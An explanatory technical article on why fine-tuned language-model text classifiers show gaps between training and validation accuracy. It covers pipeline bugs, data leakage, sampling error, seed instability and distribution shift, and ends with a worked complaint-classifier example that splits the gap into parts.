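# Diagnosing the gap between training and validation accuracy in language models fine-tuned for text classification

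## What fine-tuning a text classifier involves and what the two accuracies measure

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) describes a classifier for a company's support chat that chooses among about 250 classes. A question about what a product costs belongs to "Get product pricing", and a question about its characteristics belongs to "Get product details". A common way to build such a classifier is to fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples of the task.

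Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the finished model labels correctly. Validation accuracy is the share it labels correctly among examples that the developers kept out of training and use to guide their choices. For example, a classifier of customer complaints might label 99% of its training complaints correctly but only 68% of its validation complaints. Several explanations could fit these figures, the most obvious being that the model has memorized its training examples.

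### From a text to a loss

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic procedure for Google's language model of the same name. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 ("playing" becomes "play" and "ing"), and puts a special classification token in front. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers (12 in the smaller BERT) then revise each vector using the others. After the last layer, the classification token's vector, which contains 768 numbers, represents the whole text.

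On top of this sits the classification head, a small matrix of new weights with one row per class. Multiplying it by the front vector gives one score per class. For five classes the head has 3,840 weights, next to the 110 million that BERT already has. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here x is the text and c a class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

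Training needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are, and the standard one is cross-entropy. For N examples with correct labels y_i it is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

An example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the summed loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class gets the highest probability. So the training loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, and a few confident mistakes on validation data can raise the validation loss while accuracy stays the same.

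The training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 and three epochs on their main set of benchmark tasks, which would mean about 940 updates for 10,000 training examples. For each task, they tried four learning rates and kept the one that did best on validation data. The result also depends on the order of the examples and the starting values of the head, which are both chosen at random using a number called the seed. The larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

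### Encoders, decoders and LoRA

BERT is an encoder in which each token's vector draws on the words before and after it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later, similar encoders. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated design with versions of 149 and 395 million weights. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens of input, compared with BERT's 512. If a program cuts longer texts to fit BERT's limit, it may remove the part that determines the label.

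GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoders, which are trained to predict the next token. Each token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector covers the whole text. A developer can attach a classification head to that vector, much as with BERT's first token. Alternatively, the model can classify by generating text. The prompt lists the classes, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce the right label word, or a letter that stands for it, with cross-entropy computed over the label's tokens.

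Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared the two methods on patents in five classes, using a score that equals accuracy when each text has one label. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and a head scored 0.860, Mistral with 7 billion weights, which generated its labels, scored 0.853, and a fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 0.852. The difference between the two decoders was not statistically significant. ModernBERT was much faster, classifying about 93 texts a second, while the Llama model classified fewer than two. Larger models are not reliably more accurate here either. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and decoders with the same recipe, and an encoder with 400 million weights beat a decoder with 1 billion on MNLI, a benchmark in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does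 neither.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of new ones. A layer that multiplied its input x by a matrix W now computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only B and A, which are long and thin. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries, while B and A at a rank (their shorter side) of 8 have 12,288 in total. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. On RoBERTa-base, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million and got an average score of 87.2 on eight language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

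### Why people still fine-tune

A large model can also classify from a prompt without training on the task, in which case it has no training accuracy. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested this on the test sets of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option it is given. The prompt alone matched the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's own labels. For 13 set-ups where the prompt had fallen short, they then tried fine-tuning with 500 labelled training examples and a validation set. LoRA on an open model of 27 billion weights closed a median 97% of the gap, and fine-tuned encoders closed 59%. Since they picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, these proportions probably overstate the advantage of fine-tuning slightly. Prompting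 does score higher on some tasks. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 with a prompt scored 0.846 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 0.824.

The other reason is money. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) estimates that sorting a million news items by topic costs $6 to $10 with fine-tuned encoders and $276 to $1,272 with prompts to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, at January 2026 prices.

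### What accuracy counts, and what it leaves out

Accuracy weighs every text equally, which can hide a great deal when one class is rare. Take an invented test on 100 messages to a shop, 10 of them refund requests. A table of true against predicted classes, known as a confusion matrix, might look like this:

| | Predicted: refund request | Predicted: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class: refund request | 6 | 4 | 10 |
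| True class: other | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Accuracy is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. A program that answered "other" every time would also get 90%.

Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds, here 6 of 10 refund requests, or 60%. Precision is the share of the classifier's predictions for that class that are correct, here 6 of 12, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 0.55 for refund requests and 0.94 for the other messages. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.74, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "other" gets a macro-F1 of 0.47.

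Unlike all of these, AUC does not depend on the score threshold the classifier uses to separate yes from no. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the recall of a class against the share of non-members wrongly assigned to it as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. If a two-class model has poor validation accuracy but a high AUC, it still ranks the texts well and the threshold is probably in the wrong place.

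A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by probability and averages the difference between probability and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Šuppa and Kopčan reduced it from 0.206 to 0.048 by fitting a single number, the temperature, on 400 labelled items. Dividing all the scores by the temperature never changes which class scores highest, so a classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and fixing its calibration this way will not close a gap between training and validation accuracy.

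### Two meanings of "validation set"

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as those with different learning rates or copies saved after different epochs. They use a separate test set for the final figure, because the chosen version's lead on the validation set is probably partly due to luck. Valdes Gonzalez used 120,000 news items for training, 3,800 for validation and 3,800 for testing, with the classes in the same proportions in each set, and trained for up to four epochs. The best validation results typically came within the first epoch.

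He also proposed choosing the saved copy with the highest score, calculated as validation F1 minus the difference between validation and training F1. This rule seems doubtful because, although a gap needs explaining, a small gap is a poor goal in itself. The rule would choose a copy with 0.87 in training and 0.86 in validation, which scores 0.85, over one with 0.99 and 0.90, which scores 0.81 but does better on new texts.

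In the textbook setup, validation examples come from the same population as the training examples. The simplest way to get them is to set aside a random part of the labelled data, and according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), random splits are the typical way to evaluate a fine-tuned model. But people also use "validation set" for examples collected separately, such as from another website, from the following year, or from a different team of annotators. MNLI has one evaluation set from the genres in its training data and another from other genres. The larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the first and 85.9% on the second, so a change of genre doesn't necessarily lower accuracy much, though it may on other data.

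Interpreting the gap requires knowing where the validation examples came from. If they are a random slice of the same pool as the training examples, the only systematic difference between the two sets is that the model trained on one of them. The 31 points between 99% and 68% would then be overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted details of the training examples that do not hold for new examples from that pool. If the validation complaints came from another channel or a later period, the 31 points combine overfitting with the drop caused by the change in the data, and the two accuracies alone are not enough to work out how much each contributes.

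### Three ways in which the data can change

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts changes between training and test data into three main kinds, which also apply to changes between training and validation data. Here, p(x) is how common a text is, p(y) is how common a label is, p(x | y) is how likely a text is within a class, and p(y | x) is how likely a label is given the text. The examples in the table are invented.

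| Kind of change | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | After a faulty delivery, half the messages are refund requests, worded as before. |
| Change in the texts (covariate shift) | p(x) | p(y given x) | "I am writing to request a refund" gives way to "refund pls, still broken". |
| Change in what the label means (concept shift) | p(y given x) | often p(x) | "Cancel my order and refund me" used to count as a refund request and now counts as a cancellation. |

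Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can change accuracy even if no text becomes harder to classify. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that if the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, so does the share of each class that the classifier assigns to each label, because its answer depends only on the text. In the confusion matrix above, recall is 60% for refund requests and 93% for other messages. If refund requests rise from a tenth of the messages to half, both recalls stay the same, but accuracy drops from 90% to about 77% and precision for refund requests rises from 50% to 90%.

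There is no such guarantee when the texts change. The correct label for each wording stays the same, but the model may have trained on few or no examples of the new wordings, and measuring its accuracy on them requires labelled examples.

When a label's meaning has changed, a classifier may apply the label just as it learned to and still be marked wrong. The meaning can change without anyone announcing a new definition, because annotators often follow rules that the label's name leaves out. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan examined, the annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. They gave that label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev, which was given only the label's name, applied it to 85.

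## Checking that the gap is real

A gap between training and validation accuracy can come from a bug in the code, a small validation set or one bad training run. Texts that appear in both sets can hide a gap. Some of the checks below take minutes and others take several training runs, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### Scoring the training examples with the validation code

The easiest check is to load the finished model and score the training examples with the program that scored the validation examples. For the invented complaint classifier, training accuracy should again be about 99%. If it is much lower, the fault is in the pipeline (the code that turns a text into a prediction and compares it with a label), because the model and the texts are the same as before.

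| Fault | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label order | Each program numbers the classes in the order in which they first occur in its file. | Accuracy may be below chance, and most members of one class land in the same wrong class. |
| Truncation | The validation program cuts texts shorter, or cuts off the start instead of the end. | Short texts score as before and long ones score worse. |
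| Prompt template | A model that generates its label gets a differently worded prompt, or the classes in another order. | Some answers are not on the list of classes, or all classes get worse at once. |
| Padding | The head reads the wrong token, or the model treats filler as text. | Answers change with the batch size. |
| Dropout | The training program averages accuracy over an epoch with dropout on. | Validation accuracy is above training accuracy, or the gap grows on rescoring. |

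Padding faults are the hardest to see. A program that processes texts in batches adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length, and passes the model a mask that marks which tokens to ignore. According to *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025), leaving out this mask in Hugging Face's Transformers library makes the model treat the padding as real input.

A decoder's classification head must also find the last real token. For BioGPT, a decoder for biomedical text, Transformers used to count the real tokens and subtract one, which works only if the filler comes after the text. If four filler tokens precede a text of six tokens, the text occupies positions 4 to 9, counting from zero. The rule gives position 5, so the head uses only the second token of the text. The developers' note on the repair, *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, describes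 the resulting scores as "silently wrong". The developers had already repaired the other decoders in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, but older installations may still have the fault. If training put the filler after the text and validation puts it in front, the fault lowers only validation accuracy.

Even with a correct mask and head, the amount of padding can affect predictions. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small classifiers, then changed one setting at a time while keeping the model and texts fixed. Changing only the padded length changed about one in five labels from GPT-2 models with padding in front of the text, and none from BERT models with padding after it. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and the program counted positions from the start of the padded row, so the same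 word got a different vector when the row was longer. Counting only the real tokens removed the effect. Qwen3 encodes positions differently, and its labels did not change even with padding in front. One way to test for any of these faults is to score a few hundred texts one at a time, without padding, and compare the predictions with those from batches.

Lower numerical precision is a less likely cause. Kasa and colleagues found that it changed labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, so it could hardly produce a gap of 31 points.

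Dropout switches off a random share of the model's internal values, often 10%, at each training step. Many training programs print training accuracy averaged over the epoch, which includes predictions made with earlier weights and with dropout on. This average is usually lower than the finished model's accuracy on the same examples, so the printed gap is usually too small. Leaving dropout on during validation lowers validation accuracy and makes the gap look too large. It also makes two passes over the same texts give different scores.

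Rescoring the training examples won't reveal a fault that both programs share or a fault in the validation file, such as labels numbered differently from those in the training file. To find those faults, it helps to print and read a few dozen validation examples exactly as the model receives them, with the tokens turned back into text and the label numbers into names.

### Copies on both sides of the split

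Leakage occurs when the training set contains information about the validation examples. It makes the gap look smaller than it is, so a small gap also needs checking.

Leakage can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) assigned commodity codes to 1.26 million purchase records from California and Washington State. Because organisations keep buying the same things, about 61% of the test records in a random split had text that also appeared in the training set. On the California data, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 54.0% on texts it had trained on and 29.6% on new ones. When Gupta kept all records with the same text on the same side of the split, overall accuracy fell only from 43.8% to 40.4%, probably in part because the new training set held more varied texts. Leakage had a worse effect on comparisons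 between models. On the Washington data, DistilBERT scored about the same under the random split as a program that looks up the most similar training text (87.1% and 87.5%). With identical texts kept together, DistilBERT led by 83.0% to 79.5%.

A search for duplicates also turns up identical texts with different labels. No classifier that reads only the text can get all of these right, and its accuracy cannot exceed

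ceiling = (1/N) Σ_t max_c n(t, c)

where N is the number of examples and n(t, c) counts how often text t has label c. For the most detailed California codes, Gupta found a ceiling of 79.4%. The same sum over the training examples limits training accuracy, so a classifier of this kind that reports more than its ceiling has a fault in its measurement.

A developer with few examples may augment the data by adding altered versions of them, for instance with a word replaced by a synonym. If this happens before the split, some validation texts will be near-copies of training texts. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, examined a collection of 262,276 Reddit posts and similar texts, 43% of them altered copies. After a random split, half of the test texts came from the same original as a text in the training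 set. This was true of every test text in the schizophrenia class, which had only 500 original posts and 34,500 copies. The F1 for that class was close to 1 on the random split but 0.62 to 0.77 when originals and their copies were kept on the same side of the split.

The usual search for near-duplicates missed many of these altered copies. It compares the sets of five-word sequences in two texts and flags the pair if they share at least 80% of the distinct sequences found in either. Changing a single word can put a pair below that threshold. A 20-word text has 16 such sequences, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions then share only 11 of 21 distinct sequences, or 52%, so the search does not flag them. In the Reddit data, it flagged 29% of the test texts, but 30% of the rest still came from the same original as a training text. It is safer to split the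 original texts first, then add altered copies to the training set only. If the copies already exist, each should go in the same split as its original, and any that land in the validation set should be removed.

Cutting long posts into pieces has the same effect. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, Hammad and Rababah (2026) found leakage caused by splitting the data after cutting up the posts and repeating examples of rare classes. When they split the data by original post before these steps, macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67, according to Boulila and colleagues.

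Some overlaps matter less. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), letting posts by the same author appear on both sides of the split raised F1 by only about 0.7 points. The effect depends on the data and the model, so measuring it requires splitting the data again without the overlap and retraining.

### How precise the validation accuracy is

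A validation set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy a on n independent examples, the standard error is

SE = sqrt(a(1 − a) / n)

and about 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. With 67% on 278 examples, the standard error is sqrt(0.67 × 0.33 / 278) = 0.028, so the margin is about 5.5 points either way and the interval runs from 61.5% to 72.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. If the invented complaint classifier's 68% came from only 100 complaints, the margin would be 9 points, still far too little to explain a gap of 31. A gap of 5 points on 100 examples could easily be chance.

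The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For a classifier that gets 10 out of 10 right, it gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The Wilson interval, which Gupta uses, runs from 72% to 100% in that case. Neither method accounts for repeated texts, which are not independent and make the true margin wider.

Comparing separate intervals for two models tested on the same examples wastes information. McNemar's test counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Boulila and colleagues compared a combination of three models with the best single one on 22,380 posts. The accuracies were 94.1% and 93.6%, with overlapping intervals. But only the combination was right on 345 posts, and only the single model was right on 237. This gives a test statistic of (|345 − 237| − 1)² / (345 + 237) = 19.7, above the 3.84 threshold for significance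 at the 5% level.

### Two simple baselines

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which was 90% for the shop messages. A fine-tuned model that only matches this baseline is no more accurate than one that ignores the text.

The second baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Logistic regression or naive Bayes on word counts usually trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. The comparison is meaningful only if the baseline uses the same split as the fine-tuned model. On Boulila and colleagues' cleaned split, a bag-of-words classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.748, compared with 0.823 for the best single fine-tuned model.

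A simple method sometimes does at least as well as a fine-tuned language model. On Gupta's California data, with identical texts kept in the same split, naive Bayes scored 40.8% and DistilBERT 40.4%, against a majority baseline of 4.1%. Because naive Bayes did no worse, DistilBERT's low accuracy is not good evidence that fine-tuning failed. The California item names have a median length of 19 characters, and many have conflicting codes. On the longer Washington product titles, DistilBERT scored 83.0% and naive Bayes 76.4%.

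If a fine-tuned model scores far below a bag-of-words classifier on the same split, the pipeline and the training run are the first things to check, because the model receives the same words and also their order.

### Other seeds and failed runs

Training the same model on the same data with a different seed can give a very different result. Repeating the run with other seeds takes more compute than any other check, because each seed needs a full training run.

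Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the larger BERT model with 25 random seeds on each of three tasks. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The default recipe, from Devlin and colleagues, used three epochs. The revised recipe used 20 epochs and restored a correction that the default had left out of Adam, the method that sets the size of each weight update. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds, all multiplied by 100. MCC is a correlation between predicted and true labels, and is zero for guessing.

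| Task | Training examples | Measure | Default recipe | Revised recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,491 | Accuracy | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 3,669 | F1 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | MCC | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

With the default recipe, mean accuracy on RTE was below the majority baseline of 53%, but the best seed reached 67.5%. Someone who trained only once could have concluded, depending on the seed, that BERT can't do the task or that it does it fairly well.

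Many of the low scores came from failed runs, which Mosbach and colleagues define as runs that end at or below the majority baseline. In these runs the training loss hardly moves. With two classes it stays near ln 2, or 0.69, which is the cross-entropy of a model that gives each class a probability of one half for every text. With five equally common classes it stays near ln 5, or 1.61. Vanishing gradients caused these failures. Training updates each layer using an error signal passed back from the top of the model, and in the failed runs almost nothing reached the lower layers, so they barely changed while the top layers changed a great deal.

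The missing bias correction in Adam contributed to this. Adam's running averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the correction compensates for that. At the usual settings it multiplies the first step by sqrt(1 − 0.999) / (1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, so leaving it out makes that step about three times as large.

Small datasets had more failed runs, mainly because three epochs on a small dataset give the model few updates. When Mosbach and colleagues cut the training sets to 1,000 examples but trained for the original number of updates, nearly all the failures disappeared, although accuracy was still lower than with the full data.

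Overfitting and a failed run can both produce low validation accuracy, but training accuracy distinguishes them. An overfitted model gets nearly all its training examples right and many validation examples wrong, while a model from a failed run does badly on both, so there is hardly any gap. More regularisation, a common treatment for overfitting, would not help a model that has not fitted its training data.

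Later models can also vary widely between seeds. In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) trained each model with 10 seeds, and RoBERTa-large averaged 76.2% on RTE with a standard deviation of 15.4 points. Two runs that differed only in seed ended at 52.7% and 84.5%. Two or three failures among ten runs would give roughly this mean and standard deviation, so the mean describes neither the failed runs nor the successful ones. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already found two such clusters of BERT runs on RTE and MRPC. Listing every run is therefore better than giving only a mean.

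Model size doesn't reliably predict how much scores vary between training runs. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, much larger than RoBERTa, had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points on RTE. In a test of generated answers to medical questions, LoRA on Mistral with 7 billion weights averaged 46.1% with a standard deviation of 19.0 points, while a Qwen model of similar size had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Bui and colleagues offer their own training method as a remedy, and a recipe better suited to Mistral might have avoided some of its failures, but their results still show that an untested recipe can fail on a recent model.

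The spread across seeds also depends on the dataset. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reported a variance over five seeds of 18.22 on RTE and 0.07 on QQP, a much larger set of question pairs. These are standard deviations of 4.3 and about 0.3 points. No seed, including the popular 42, was best on every dataset. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), RoBERTa averaged 69.7% over ten seeds on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and one run on another dataset had no true positives.

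Part of the spread between seeds is sampling error, because equally good models make mistakes on different examples, and the rest is variation in true accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated the two with 1,000 runs each of the smaller and larger BERT on MRPC. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The confidence interval for a single run doesn't include this variation, which can be larger than the sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used LoRA on reasoning tasks rather than classification, variation between seeds was about twice the sampling error.

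Three to five seeds are usually enough to show whether a gap of 31 points is typical, though they can miss a rare failure. Reporting only the best seed's validation accuracy reintroduces mild leakage. On 2,047 tabular datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that choosing models, settings or seeds by their held-out results raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.045.

### A reported case of overfitting

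In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025) sorted exam questions and learning outcomes into six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating. They had 600 sentences, 100 per level, and kept 20% for testing. They conclude that BERT overfitted severely and that a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that uses word counts, did best after they added altered sentences.

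| Model | Accuracy without augmentation | Accuracy with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kumar and colleagues do not say whether they augmented the data before splitting it, so it is unclear whether the 0.94 is sound. Their methods section describes the split first, but their experiments section describes the augmentation first.

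The reported augmentation rate is about 10% "in most experiments", or some 60 new sentences. If these were added before the split, about 19 of 132 test sentences would have had a variant in the training set. Getting all 19 right would raise an accuracy of 0.75 by less than 4 points, while the reported gain is 19 points. It would also be surprising if 60 sentences with a synonym swapped in raised accuracy by 19 points without leakage. Perhaps the rate was higher for this model, in which case leakage could explain much more of the gain. A test on original sentences alone, split off before any augmentation, would settle whether the gain is real. Until then, the 0.94 is weak evidence for the simpler model.

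There is another reason to doubt that BERT overfitted. Its accuracy of 0.35 on 120 test sentences has a margin of error of 8.5 points, so it did better than the 0.17 expected from guessing. But it scored far below logistic regression on word counts, and below RoBERTa, which was trained on the same few sentences. Kumar and colleagues report training accuracies above 0.95 and validation scores around 0.80 to 0.90, which cannot describe a model that scored 0.35, and they give no separate training accuracy for BERT. They trained for 5 to 10 epochs. With batches of 16, that would be 150 to 300 updates, fewer than the roughly 470 in the default recipe, which often failed on RTE. A training accuracy near 100% would mean BERT overfitted, as they say, but one near 35% would mean it had barely learned the task and needed longer training or another seed.

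## Separating overfitting from a change in the data

When the validation examples come from a different place or period than the training examples, a third accuracy is needed to separate overfitting from a change in the data. The developer sets aside a random part of the pool that the training examples come from, trains the model again on the rest, and measures accuracy on the part set aside. This part is the matched held-out set. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls it the "training dev set". The gap then splits in two:

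training − validation = (training − matched held-out) + (matched held-out − validation)

The gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on the matched held-out set is overfitting. The gap between accuracy on the matched held-out set and accuracy on the validation set is shift, the effect of the change in the data, since the model trained on neither set.

The equation always holds, because the middle term cancels out. How well the two parts measure overfitting and shift depends on how the developer builds the held-out set. A model can't be properly tested on texts it has trained on, so the developer has to retrain it without the held-out texts and measure all three accuracies on the retrained model. Near-copies of the held-out texts in the training set would cause some of the overfitting to be counted as shift. The developer should also avoid using the held-out set to choose the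 number of epochs or the learning rate, which would overstate the shift too. Choosing them by validation accuracy makes the shift look slightly smaller than it is.

### Earlier studies that separated the parts

The best-known precedent comes from image classification. For almost ten years, developers had compared models on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Recht and colleagues wrote the difference between the two error rates as a sum:

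L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the error on the old test set S, and L_D is the error on the whole population D that S came from. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its population. The first term is the adaptivity gap, which arises when people repeatedly choose models by their results on the same test set. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from a real difference between the populations. The third is sampling error, which with 10,000 images is at most about 1 point either way, too small to explain the drop.

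Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models on the original ImageNet test set and a new one to separate the effect of test-set reuse from that of a change in the data. If reuse had caused the drop in accuracy, gains on the original set should have carried over less and less to the new one. Each extra point on the original set instead went with about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. They concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause, but conceded that their test would miss a reuse effect that lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points. Detecting such an effect would require a fresh random sample from the original pool, which a matched held-out set provides.

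The distribution gap depended on small choices in building the new test set. Crowd workers had judged whether each photograph fitted its label. Accuracies were 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when the new set contained the photographs workers accepted most often, but 11.8 points lower when it was built to match the original's acceptance rates. The matching was also inaccurate, because a few workers per image give only a noisy estimate of the acceptance rate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Splitting one pool of data at random is therefore a more reliable way to get two sets with the same distribution than collecting data twice under the same instructions.

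Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did the same for text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using a task where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. They tested more than 100 models on new passages and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. On new passages from Wikipedia, the original source, scores differed by only 1.5 points on average, so years of reusing the same test set had caused little overfitting. The average drop was 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People answering the same questions lost at most 3 points, which makes it unlikely that the new questions were simply harder.

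*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) describes an experiment closer to the retraining step. The task was word tagging, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations. Liu and Ritter tested models trained on 1990s Reuters news on Reuters articles from December 2020. They also reshuffled the old articles into new training and test sets and trained again. One older kind of network lost 20.3% of its F1 on the 2020 news but gained 2.5% on the reshuffled test set, so the loss came from the change in the news, not from reuse of the old test set. RoBERTa-large lost nothing on either. A gap of 24 years between training and test data therefore doesn't guarantee a drop, and any drop has to be measured for each model.

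### The complaint classifier worked through

Suppose a classifier sorts a company's messages into complaints and other messages. The company has 6,000 labelled messages, a tenth of them complaints. It sets aside 1,000 at random, keeping the same proportion of complaints, and trains the classifier on the other 5,000. The validation set contains 1,000 messages collected later, half of them complaints. Of these validation messages, 200 (100 complaints and 100 others) concern a product category absent from the training data.

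| Messages | Other messages correct | Complaints correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,500 of 4,500 | 450 of 500 | 99% |
| Matched held-out | 882 of 900 | 48 of 100 | 93% |
| Validation, familiar products | 392 of 400 | 192 of 400 | 73% |
| Validation, new product category | (100 of 200 in both classes together) | | 50% |
| Validation, all | | | 68.4% |

The total gap is 99 − 68.4 = 30.6 points. Overfitting accounts for 6 of those points, which is the drop in accuracy from the training messages to the matched held-out set.

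The next step changes only the class proportions. On the held-out set, recall is 98% for other messages and 48% for complaints. If complaints rise from a tenth of the messages to half and both recalls stay the same, accuracy falls by 20 points to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 48% = 73%.

The new product category accounts for the rest. Accuracy on this category is 23 points lower than on familiar products, and it makes up a fifth of the validation set, so it lowers overall validation accuracy by 0.2 × 23 = 4.6 points. The three parts, 6, 20 and 4.6, add up to 30.6 points.

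### What the steps assume, and why their order matters

The first step assumes that the held-out messages are a random sample of the pool and have no copies in the training set. The second assumes that the messages within each class are like those in the training data. Lipton and colleagues proved that recall stays the same under this condition. The second assumption can be checked here because recall on the familiar validation messages is also 98% and 48%. Real figures would rarely agree so closely. With 100 complaints in one set and 400 in the other, chance could produce a difference of about 11 points in recall.

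The third step assumes that the 200 messages differ from the others only in product category, and that annotators labelled them by the same rules as before. If a new team counted every mention of a refund as a complaint, some of the 4.6 points would come from the change in labelling. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes how to divide a drop in accuracy between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and labels. The method compares errors on inputs that occur in both datasets, so it can't be used here, because no training message is about the new products. Someone has to read the messages and check their labels instead.

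The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the class proportions change first, while the model is still scored on its training messages. Training recall is 90% for complaints and 100% for other messages, so accuracy at equal proportions is 95%, a drop of only 4 points. Moving from training to held-out messages then lowers accuracy by 22 points, from 95% to 73%.

| Part of the gap | Overfitting first | Proportions first | Average |
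|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 6 | 22 | 14 |
| Class proportions | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| New product category | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

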